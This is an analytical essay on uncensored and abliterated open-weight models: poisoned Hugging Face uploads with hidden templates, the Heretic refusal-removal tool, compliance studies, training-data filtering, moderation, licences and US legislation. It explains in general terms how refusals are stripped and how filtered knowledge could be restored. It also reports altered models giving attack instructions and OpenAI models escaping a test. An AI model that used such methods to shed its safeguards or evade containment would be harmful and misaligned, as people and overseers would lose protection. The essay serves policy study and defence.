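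Other parts depend on knowing the community. The most popular of the malicious models had 1,488 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and a well-known producer's name in its title. A newcomer might take the name as a sign of quality or, after noticing that a different account had uploaded the model, as a sign of fraud. Neither conclusion is safe, because honest redistributors routinely put the producer's name on their copies. Someone who had spent months on a forum would know which redistributors people normally use and might wonder why a stranger was offering this model. This is close to what Collins calls collective knowledge, since it comes from taking part in the group and changes as members come and go.

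Forums seem well placed to pass this on, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Members of r/LocalLLaMA often told one another which models had worked well for them, but that advice was about quality, not malware. Nobody has tested whether regular readers of a forum choose safer files than newcomers do. Even an experienced member could have downloaded one of the two spying models in the first few days, when its template was still clean, and later received the harmful version by updating it. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had also warned that an attacker can display a clean template on a model's page while the downloaded file contains a different one.

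Software can do some of the checking. Düzgün has published a free program that looks for hidden instructions and data in model files and can rebuild a clean copy. Cornelißen had not tested it and warns that a clean result does not make an unknown source trustworthy.

People who can alter a model themselves can download the original from its developer and remove the refusals, so they don't have to trust a stranger's file. They still have to trust the program that removes the refusals, but they can use the same program for every model.

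## How much does a model that no longer refuses enable?

Someone who downloads an uncensored model, or makes one with Heretic, can expect it to answer more of their requests, but the answers may not be useful. How often a model answers instead of refusing is separate from how well it can answer. A small model might answer every chemistry question and get most of them wrong, while a large one might refuse questions it could answer correctly. Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model and can damage the knowledge it already has.

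How much removing refusals enables depends on the request. Any fluent model can write a horror story or a misleading advertisement, so a user who gets past the refusal has nearly everything they wanted. Technical help also requires a model that knows the subject.

### How often altered models comply

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj measured models' willingness to comply. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, from 1,303 accounts, by searching for words such as "uncensored". Some of his search terms, including "roleplay", don't imply that anybody removed a refusal, so the figure counts models that somebody had probably altered. Testing them all would have taken too much computing, so he compared 20 altered models from the main families with five unmodified ones.

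On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, which comes from an earlier version of the study.

Compliance varied considerably around both averages. One unmodified model complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The most compliant altered model answered nearly every request. The increase also varied by subject, with compliance rising from almost nothing to more than 75% for requests for harmful instructions and rising least for requests for biased statements.

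Sokhansanj found no clear effect of size. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, above several much larger ones. But 20 models are too few to rule out an effect, especially as they also differed in family and in how their producers had altered them. The test included no models with fewer than about 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in his collection was about 8 billion, so it provides little evidence about the models people most often publish.

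### What counts as compliance

The test had 50 requests, which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drafted and Sokhansanj edited by hand. He avoided the well-known public test sets because producers might have used them to alter their models. GPT-5 then sorted every answer into one of six categories. Sokhansanj counted partial and full compliance as compliance, and everything else, including errors and gibberish, as non-compliance.

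To check the sorting, he labelled 300 answers himself. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time about whether an answer complied, while the weakest of the five models he tried as a judge agreed only 68.3% of the time. A compliance rate can therefore depend heavily on the judge, so it is risky to compare rates from studies that used different judges. The close agreement shows that GPT-5 applied the categories as he did, but another person might have labelled the answers differently.

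The scoring did not measure whether answers were correct, so a model could be rated as fully complying with a request for technical instructions even if the instructions would never work.

Many of the 50 requests, though, have no right answer. Most ask for deceptive or persuasive writing, or for the design of an unfair system, and only a few ask for technical instructions. Nearly half concern things that Chinese rules restrict, including political criticism that is legal in many other countries. The 80.0% is therefore good evidence that altered models will write deceptive text, which they can probably do well, but much weaker evidence that they can supply expertise.

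Sokhansanj goes further and concludes that people can remove a model's safeguards without making it less capable. His own evidence is that only 3.2% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unmodified models' answers. That measure would catch a model that repeats the same word endlessly, but not one that is fluent and wrong. He also cites earlier studies in which altered models did about as well as the originals on general tests. This is better evidence, but researchers altered those models, and a beginner might do more damage.

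Size probably affects ability more than compliance. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, that the gap in dangerous capability between models with safeguards and the same models without them widens as models get larger. This is compatible with Sokhansanj's result, because a large altered model may comply no more readily than a small one but still give more knowledgeable answers.

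### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Another kind of safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before pre-training so that the model has little chance to learn it. If someone later strips out the refusals, the model will answer questions on that subject, but its answers won't be useful. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the AI research group EleutherAI, gives the example that a model without knowledge of how to make a bomb is unlikely to be helpful even if it never refuses.

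O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper on the same project. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. A first filter, which needed little computing, flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A second filter, a small language model trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge whether a flagged document was about the subject. For the main phase of training, they removed everything the first filter flagged, about 8% of the documents. For a shorter final phase, they again removed everything flagged in one version, about 9%, and used both filters in another, which removed about 5%. Running the second filter took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

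The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The standard test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

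On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Since none of them had been through refusal training, the low scores must have come from missing knowledge.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of models with safeguards added after pre-training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

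Later work suggests that filtering can be made stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, reaching a given level in medicine took about 7,000 times as much computing, and the effect grew with scale. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step that actively suppresses the unwanted knowledge during pre-training. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Both results come from models much smaller than most people would choose to download.

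Some developers already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Developers of general language models have also reported filtering for safety, but EleutherAI found that none of them described their methods. A person who alters such a model therefore cannot easily tell what its developers filtered out.

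### The limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They studied text-only models of one size, without the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and stopped once the unfiltered version could answer half the questions on the standard biology test. Other open models of similar size are more capable. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows facts, but a dangerous project would require much more. The researchers also warn that someone might find a better way to recover the knowledge, and that removing so much text could affect a model in ways the usual tests miss.

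Filtering also does nothing about information that a user supplies. If a document contains the answer, a filtered model can read it there.

Filtering training data also does not seem to work for every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering might keep a model from advising on a pathogen but would hardly stop it from writing a scam message, which takes only ordinary persuasive writing. Most of Sokhansanj's 50 requests are more like the scam message.

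A filter can also remove useful material. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, one reviewer wanted to keep a sentence of practical medical information because people with the condition would be worse off without it. Another objected to the loss of some political viewpoints. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress information for political reasons. People who share Weidmann's fears about freedom of thought have more reason to worry about filtering than about refusals. Users who get a refusal can at least see that something is missing, and Heretic can often remove the refusal, but they may not notice a gap in the training data, which Heretic cannot fill.

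### Do some "uncensored" models still avoid words?

In April 2026, the Morgin.ai article *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want* claimed that something like this already happens. In the argument it provoked on the technology forum Hacker News, one of the people behind the article explained that they had fine-tuned an uncensored model to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, because they hoped to bet on which words she would use. The model kept softening her most charged words, however much they trained it.

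The article calls this a "flinch", which it defines as the difference between the probability a word deserves "on pure fluency grounds" and the probability the model gives it. Several readers thought the measure was unsound. One asked how anybody could know what probability a word deserves. In the article's example, a family faces immediate ____ "without any legal recourse", and the expected word seems to have been "deportation". The reader searched online for the opening words and found them followed by "eviction", "grief" and "uncertainty", which are all fluent. Another reader wanted a control group of harmless words, such as the names of foods. If models showed a flinch on those words too, the measure would be detecting something other than censorship.

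One commenter suggested filtering as the cause. He argued that a model trained on little hate speech or erotica can't write it at the same level just because it no longer refuses. That is plausible, but the thread contains no test of it. O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies counts slightly against it, since a manner of speaking is a tendency, which further training should restore fairly easily. Later stages of training may also have had effects that removing refusals doesn't undo, or the hobbyists may have fine-tuned the model badly. Comparing two models that differed only in their filtering would help settle the matter.

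The claim is also about vocabulary. A model that avoids a slur may still know chemistry well, so even a real flinch would be weak evidence about what dangerous knowledge the model has. It would mainly be another reason not to read much into the label "uncensored".

### What a guide leaves out

A reader can successfully follow a guide to removing refusals and still have a model that is no use for their purpose, because the developer may have filtered out the relevant knowledge. Someone would then have to put it back. The machine-learning part of that might be easy. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Their own long runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips.

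O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part. The documents they used were a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous ones, and came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted dangerous documents would have to know which sources matter and which are wrong. That requires expertise in biology, some of it unwritten, which neither Heretic nor a tutorial on abliteration provides. How good the text would have to be is unknown, since the researchers left that question to later work.

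Supplying documents to the model instead of retraining it avoids this work but also reduces what the model contributes. The filtered models could answer questions when researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, but the questions were written so that a non-expert could answer them easily from the passage. The result shows that a filtered model can look something up, but not that it could give sound advice about laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the passage could read it without a model, though a model might still save them time or explain the terms.

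Preserving quality is another of the four tasks in removing safeguards, and it is difficult even when nobody has filtered anything. Even a correct answer may not be enough, because novices with leading AI models in the wet-lab trial finished the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without them.

All this protects least against people who already know the subject. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced ransomware by combining an uncensored model with a more capable one that still had its safeguards. They could presumably tell which parts of the output were good. Someone with that knowledge may need only a model that doesn't refuse, and a guide can show them how to get one.

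### Measurements that would separate the causes

A compliance rate alone doesn't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or was damaged when its safeguards were removed. Dombrowski and colleagues score three things separately: how often a model complies with dangerous requests, how accurately it answers harmless questions on related subjects, and how well it answers ordinary questions. They multiply the first two scores to estimate dangerous capability. A model that complied with 80% of dangerous requests but got only half of the harmless questions right would score 0.40. They acknowledge that this estimate is only a proxy, since a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. They tested only two families of models.

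Scores for the same model before and after alteration would point to different causes:

| Compliance after alteration | Accuracy on harmless questions about the subject | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | High before and after | Refusals were the main barrier |
| Higher | High before, lower after | The alteration damaged the model |
| Higher | Low before and after | The model never had the knowledge |

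In the last case, the developer may have filtered the data, or the model may be too small to have learnt the subject. An unfiltered model of the same size and training would show which explanation is right, but usually only the developer could afford to make one. It would also help to measure how much further training the model needs to catch up, as Glarou and Jaggi did for medicine.

To test how much skill matters, a trial could have beginners follow the guides and experienced producers alter the same original model, then compare the results using the same scores. If the beginners' models complied as often but answered less accurately, the guides would be enough to remove refusals but not to preserve quality. Subject experts should also mark some full answers without knowing which model wrote them, because a model can pick the right option in a test and still write instructions that nobody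 could follow.

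## Can moderation, law or the loss of a maintainer stop the spread?

Some time after early March 2026, an account that had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. The account was the second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' survey, having made 11% of the copies. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed it, or why, so this may not have been moderation. Users lost the same models either way, so the case still helps show what removing a large supplier can do.

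### Why the copies persist

When a redistributor's page disappears, the producer's original may still be on Hugging Face, and other redistributors may have compressed it too. The model may also be in Ollama's catalogue, which Hugging Face does not control, and on the computers of people who downloaded it, any of whom can upload it again.

10a Labs says the 936 copies persist elsewhere but gives no count. Copies of the popular models probably do. For an obscure model, the account may have offered the only version small enough for a home computer, and users would then have to wait for somebody else to compress the original. A researcher could check by searching for each of the 936.

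According to 10a Labs, removing a producer's page hardly reduces supply, because each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies that stay up after the page is gone. But the survey doesn't show how many originals have no copies. For those, removing the producer's page would remove the only public version.

10a Labs concludes that redistribution is the most concentrated stage of the supply. Three redistributors made more than half of the copies, so action against them would affect far more models than action against three producers. The account that disappeared was one of the three. The smallest of the three says it is part of the largest one's team, so a single team may have made about 40% of all the copies.

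The team may be easy to replace, though. Much of the job is automatic, and none of it requires knowing how refusals work. Perhaps so few people do it on a large scale because those few already do it well. If the team stopped, others might take over within weeks. A researcher could check this by seeing whether other redistributors began to compress the kinds of model that the missing account had specialised in.

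Action against redistributors would also affect people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. 10a Labs says 6% of the output from the smallest of the three is uncensored, but the survey's own counts, 364 out of more than 26,000, imply about 1.4%. Closing that account would remove roughly 16 to 70 other models for every uncensored one. The fourth-largest redistributor is a community of about 4,000 members who convert models to run on Apple computers. 10a Labs acknowledges that changes at this level would affect both commercial and hobbyist users, whatever their intentions.

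Hugging Face could instead let redistributors keep their accounts but forbid them to compress uncensored models. This would keep compressed copies of ordinary models available, but it would still hurt the novelists and security researchers who use uncensored ones lawfully. The rule would also be easy to evade. The account that disappeared had picked out models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and descriptions, and a platform would probably have to start the same way. Producers could stop using those words, which would make it harder for users to find their models but also for researchers to count them.

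### What the platforms allow

Model-hosting platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by WYSU. A model altered to refuse less seldom fits that description, because its producer weakened refusals in general and left the purpose to the user. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models, so it evidently tolerates them.

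Hugging Face has restricted other models. In 2022, it blocked access to a language model that Yannic Kilcher, later a co-founder of Open Assistant, had trained on posts from an abusive section of the forum 4chan, but copies remained available elsewhere. In November 2026, it disabled the five models with hidden malware. Malware is an easier case for a platform because it harms the person who downloads it and has no lawful use to protect.

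The other platforms' rules mostly concern harm and illegality. GitHub forbids using it to support active attacks or malware campaigns, but allows security research that could help either attackers or defenders. YouTube bans videos that show viewers how to use computers to steal credentials or cause serious harm. Discord prohibits hacking, and Reddit prohibits illegal content. A video on breaking into other people's accounts would clearly violate such rules, but a guide to removing refusals from a model on the reader's own computer usually would not, unless its author recommended using the modified model for a crime.

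Material about uncensored models and how to make them stays online on major platforms. Heretic's code was openly available on GitHub for a year, PewDiePie demonstrated the program on YouTube, and members of r/LocalLLaMA discuss uncensored models using their own names for these models. There seems to be no public record of Reddit, Discord, YouTube or GitHub removing a guide merely because it taught people to remove refusals. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because the companies report removals under broad headings and moderators rarely announce the deletion of a single thread.

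If a platform banned the guides, the effect would depend on how people find them. Someone who would have learned of Heretic from a recommended video might never hear of it. If a Discord server is removed, its members can join a replacement through a new invitation link, although they lose the old answers. Criminal forums would ignore the ban. Moderation would therefore deter curious people more than determined ones, although deterring determined people matters more for preventing serious harm.

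### Licences and copyright

Developers can also assert their rights in the models they release. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a repository connected with its LLaMA model and against the repository's forks, which are copies kept under other users' accounts (Meta, 2023). Meta had checked only a sample of the forks but asked GitHub to treat all or most of them as infringing.

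That notice was not about refusals, and it did not stop people from working with Meta's models. By early 2026, Llama models made up 52% of the Western-made models of known origin in 10a Labs' survey, or roughly 30% of the whole collection. By then Meta was letting anyone download its weights and controlling their use through a licence.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* lets people distribute altered versions of the model but requires them to begin the new model's name with "Llama" and include Meta's copyright notice. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a commentary on the Llama 3 licence, explains that Meta can end the licence for any breach and require the user to delete the model and everything derived from it. It adds that courts in some countries may not enforce these terms.

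In May 2026, Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice about altered versions of its Llama models, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project removed them from every repository it controlled, but it could not remove versions that other people had made with Heretic and published themselves. The notice did not cover the program itself.

A licence can work against someone who is publicly named and willing to comply, but it is much less useful against more than a thousand producers, many known only by a username and some in countries where Meta would struggle to sue. Özcan and colleagues think such terms are often hard to enforce, and point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. A developer can also enforce only its own terms. If Meta became very strict, producers could alter other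 companies' models, some of which come with almost no conditions.

### The end of Heretic's development

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ended his work on Heretic on 28 November 2026. Police found him dead the next day.

Heretic still works, and because it is free software, anyone who has a copy may run, change and share it without its author's help. GitHub advises developers who end a project to consider leaving the code online, because someone may later fork it or reuse part of it, but it makes an exception for code that the developer believes is actively harmful. The models people have already made with Heretic also still work, because they are ordinary files that don't depend on the program.

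A great many of those files are in use, if Weidmann's figures are right. PulseAugur's *Heretic tool removes Llama 3.3 guardrails, sees 13M downloads* reports that in May he put downloads of models made with Heretic at 13 million. HeadTopics gave his last reported figure as more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone. Nobody has independently confirmed either total, and both are counts of downloads, not people.

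New models are the harder problem. A program like Heretic has to locate the parts of a model it edits, and developers sometimes arrange those parts differently. Someone then has to find out what changed and adapt the program. Most users probably can't, but only one of them has to, and HeadTopics describes Weidmann as the main developer, which implies that others had contributed.

The case can therefore show whether the necessary skill was concentrated in one person, as some people who think skill still matters would expect. Nothing has changed for beginners working with models that the program already supports, so the case provides no evidence about whether they can alter those models. The first few weeks will also reveal little, because most people alter models with familiar designs.

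Two monthly figures would be the most informative. One is Heretic's share of newly altered models, which was 54% in early 2026. The other is how long it takes for an altered version to appear after a developer releases a model with a new design. Together, the two figures would distinguish several outcomes:

| Heretic's share | Altered versions of new designs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | As quick as before | Other people are maintaining the program |
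| Falling | As quick as before | Producers have moved to other tools |
| Steady | Late or missing | Producers use the program only on designs it already supports |
| Falling | Late or missing | Few people have the skill to replace Weidmann |

It would be useful to count the forks whose owners have added support for a new design, the strangers who report that it works, and the error reports that go unanswered. The total number of forks would be a poor substitute, because a fork takes one click and many people copy a project when they fear it may disappear, without ever changing a line.

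Other events could confuse the results. News of Weidmann's death, for example, may have brought Heretic new users. Comparing new designs with minor updates of old ones would help, because publicity should affect both, while a shortage of maintainers should mainly affect the new designs. Researchers should also test the altered models, because a hurried adaptation might remove refusals but do more damage than Weidmann's version would have, and neither figure would show this.

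### Laws against manuals and tools

Governments can make it a crime to publish a guide or even to own one, although they rarely do. In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it a crime to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item with advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and the prosecution does not have to show that anyone followed the advice.

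The Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, extended this to AI. It created an offence of possessing, making or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also widened the offence concerning manuals to cover advice on using AI to make such images. A later amendment was to let approved organisations test whether models can generate these images, since such testing might otherwise be illegal.

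These offences depend on what the guide or tool is for. A general tutorial on weakening a language model's refusals doesn't mention child abuse, and a program like Heretic isn't made for generating images. The offences would not normally cover either, even though someone could use the resulting model to write something abhorrent. They would cover a person who adapted an image model to generate child abuse images and wrote instructions for others.

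The US federal law on bomb-making instructions has a similar limit. It forbids teaching someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent crime, or knows that the learner intends this. Someone who posts a public tutorial doesn't know who will read it, so a prosecutor would usually struggle to prove either condition.

A government could ban all guides to removing refusals, whatever their purpose. It would then have to decide whether a research paper on refusals counted as a guide, and whether a company could still adjust an open-weight model that refused its customers' harmless questions. The ban would also need to reach authors abroad, such as Weidmann, a German who lived in India and published on an American website.

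### After the demonstration in Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE and a House committee showed US lawmakers what altered models can produce, in a closed demonstration to which every member of the House of Representatives was invited. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), which reproduces a report by Politico, explains that researchers concealed the names of the models, some American and some foreign. In one comparison, a model with its safeguards intact refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

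Battafarano reports in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* that members also typed their own requests. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another Republican, Gabe Evans, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

This was good evidence that altered models comply, but not that their answers were correct. Few members of Congress could tell a workable nuclear weapon design from a convincing fake, and the published accounts don't mention an expert checking the answers. Garbarino could better judge the answer to his own question, but much of what a model could tell him about where politicians go is public.

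Little of what followed dealt with altered models. On 4 June, the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, chaired by Andy Ogles, held a hearing on frontier models (the most capable ones) and AI coding tools. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, an industry body for frontier developers, a security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The same day, two other members published a large draft bill whose many provisions included a request for a report on the security of model weights and open-source software.

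In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached outside systems, two House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the government order developers to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that it would cover systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI. A hobbyist using Heretic falls far below both thresholds. A developer above both could shut down its own service, but not copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

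The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require the developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside review. It came from the same package as the June draft, and no part of that package had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reviewers would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

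As reported, none of these bills would punish anyone for publishing a guide or an altered model. The November bill could still matter, because a review before release comes while the weights can still be kept private. Like tiered release, it would not affect models that are already public and might not reach foreign developers. Chinese companies made the original models for 38% of the repositories in 10a Labs' survey. A separate bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, which would hardly affect hobbyists.

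Congress is also considering legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of their Chinese rivals, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the legislation succeeds, people who remove safeguards will have more models to alter.

### When publishing helps attackers

The case for any rule about guides depends on whether publishing them does more harm than good. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, examined part of this question by considering how publishing AI research affects misuse. Publication can help both attackers who want to misuse the work and defenders who want to prevent that, so its effect on misuse depends on which side gains more.

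Publication helps attackers little if they already have the knowledge, would soon get it anyway, can't understand it or lack the means to apply it. It helps defenders if it leads them to look for a remedy, provided an effective one exists and there is a practical way to spread it.

These conditions often favour publishing a flaw in ordinary software, because the developer can usually repair it and most users receive the repair as an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their work. For instance, a method for producing convincing fake text exploits people's trust, which a software update can't fix.

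Akerman points out that the research behind abliteration has been public since 2024, so attackers already had much of the knowledge in the tutorials. One more tutorial in 2026 therefore gives a determined attacker almost nothing. But people could use the same argument to excuse each tutorial, even if all of them together had made the work much easier. The first clear guide to a method probably matters far more than later ones.

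The second condition counts against tutorials. A research paper on refusals is of little use to someone who can't turn it into code, and a good tutorial is meant to help that reader. A program like Heretic helps them even more. The better a guide teaches, the more potential attackers can use it, although many of them could also download a model with its safeguards already removed.

The original research showed that refusals are easy to remove, which gives developers a reason to try other protections, such as data filtering. But they learn nothing more from a beginner's guide to a method they already know. Any remedy is also hard to spread, because it can protect only future models.

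On this reasoning, the case for publishing is strongest for research that reveals a new weakness, and weakest for a tool that lets anyone exploit it in a model already released. Most tutorials fall between the two. Even so, deleting an old tutorial may not do much good, since attackers can now find the same method in many other places.

### Speech and research

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only misuse, so a guide could fail their test and still be worth publishing for other reasons. Freedom of thought was one such reason for Weidmann. Others would object to any authority that decides which technical explanations the public may read, even if its first decisions were reasonable.

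In the United States, the objection to restricting this know-how is legal as well as moral. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeal judges held that the source code of an encryption program was speech protected by the constitution. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a final ruling on the question. Courts may therefore treat a written tutorial as speech more readily than a program that removes safeguards by itself, although a notebook is partly both.

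Researchers have a more practical objection, which is that outsiders need to know an attacker's methods to check a developer's claim that its safeguards are hard to remove. If only large laboratories had those methods, the public would have to trust companies' accounts of their own products. Sokhansanj could measure how altered models behave because their producers had published them.

Researchers could publish their results and explanations but give working code only to people with a good reason to have it. Somebody would have to judge those reasons, and would probably favour applicants from well-known universities over researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Another compromise, often used by software researchers, is to tell the developer about a flaw some weeks before publishing it. That gives the developer time to repair a hosted service. The delay would help much less with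 an open-weight model, unless the developer heard about the flaw before releasing the weights.
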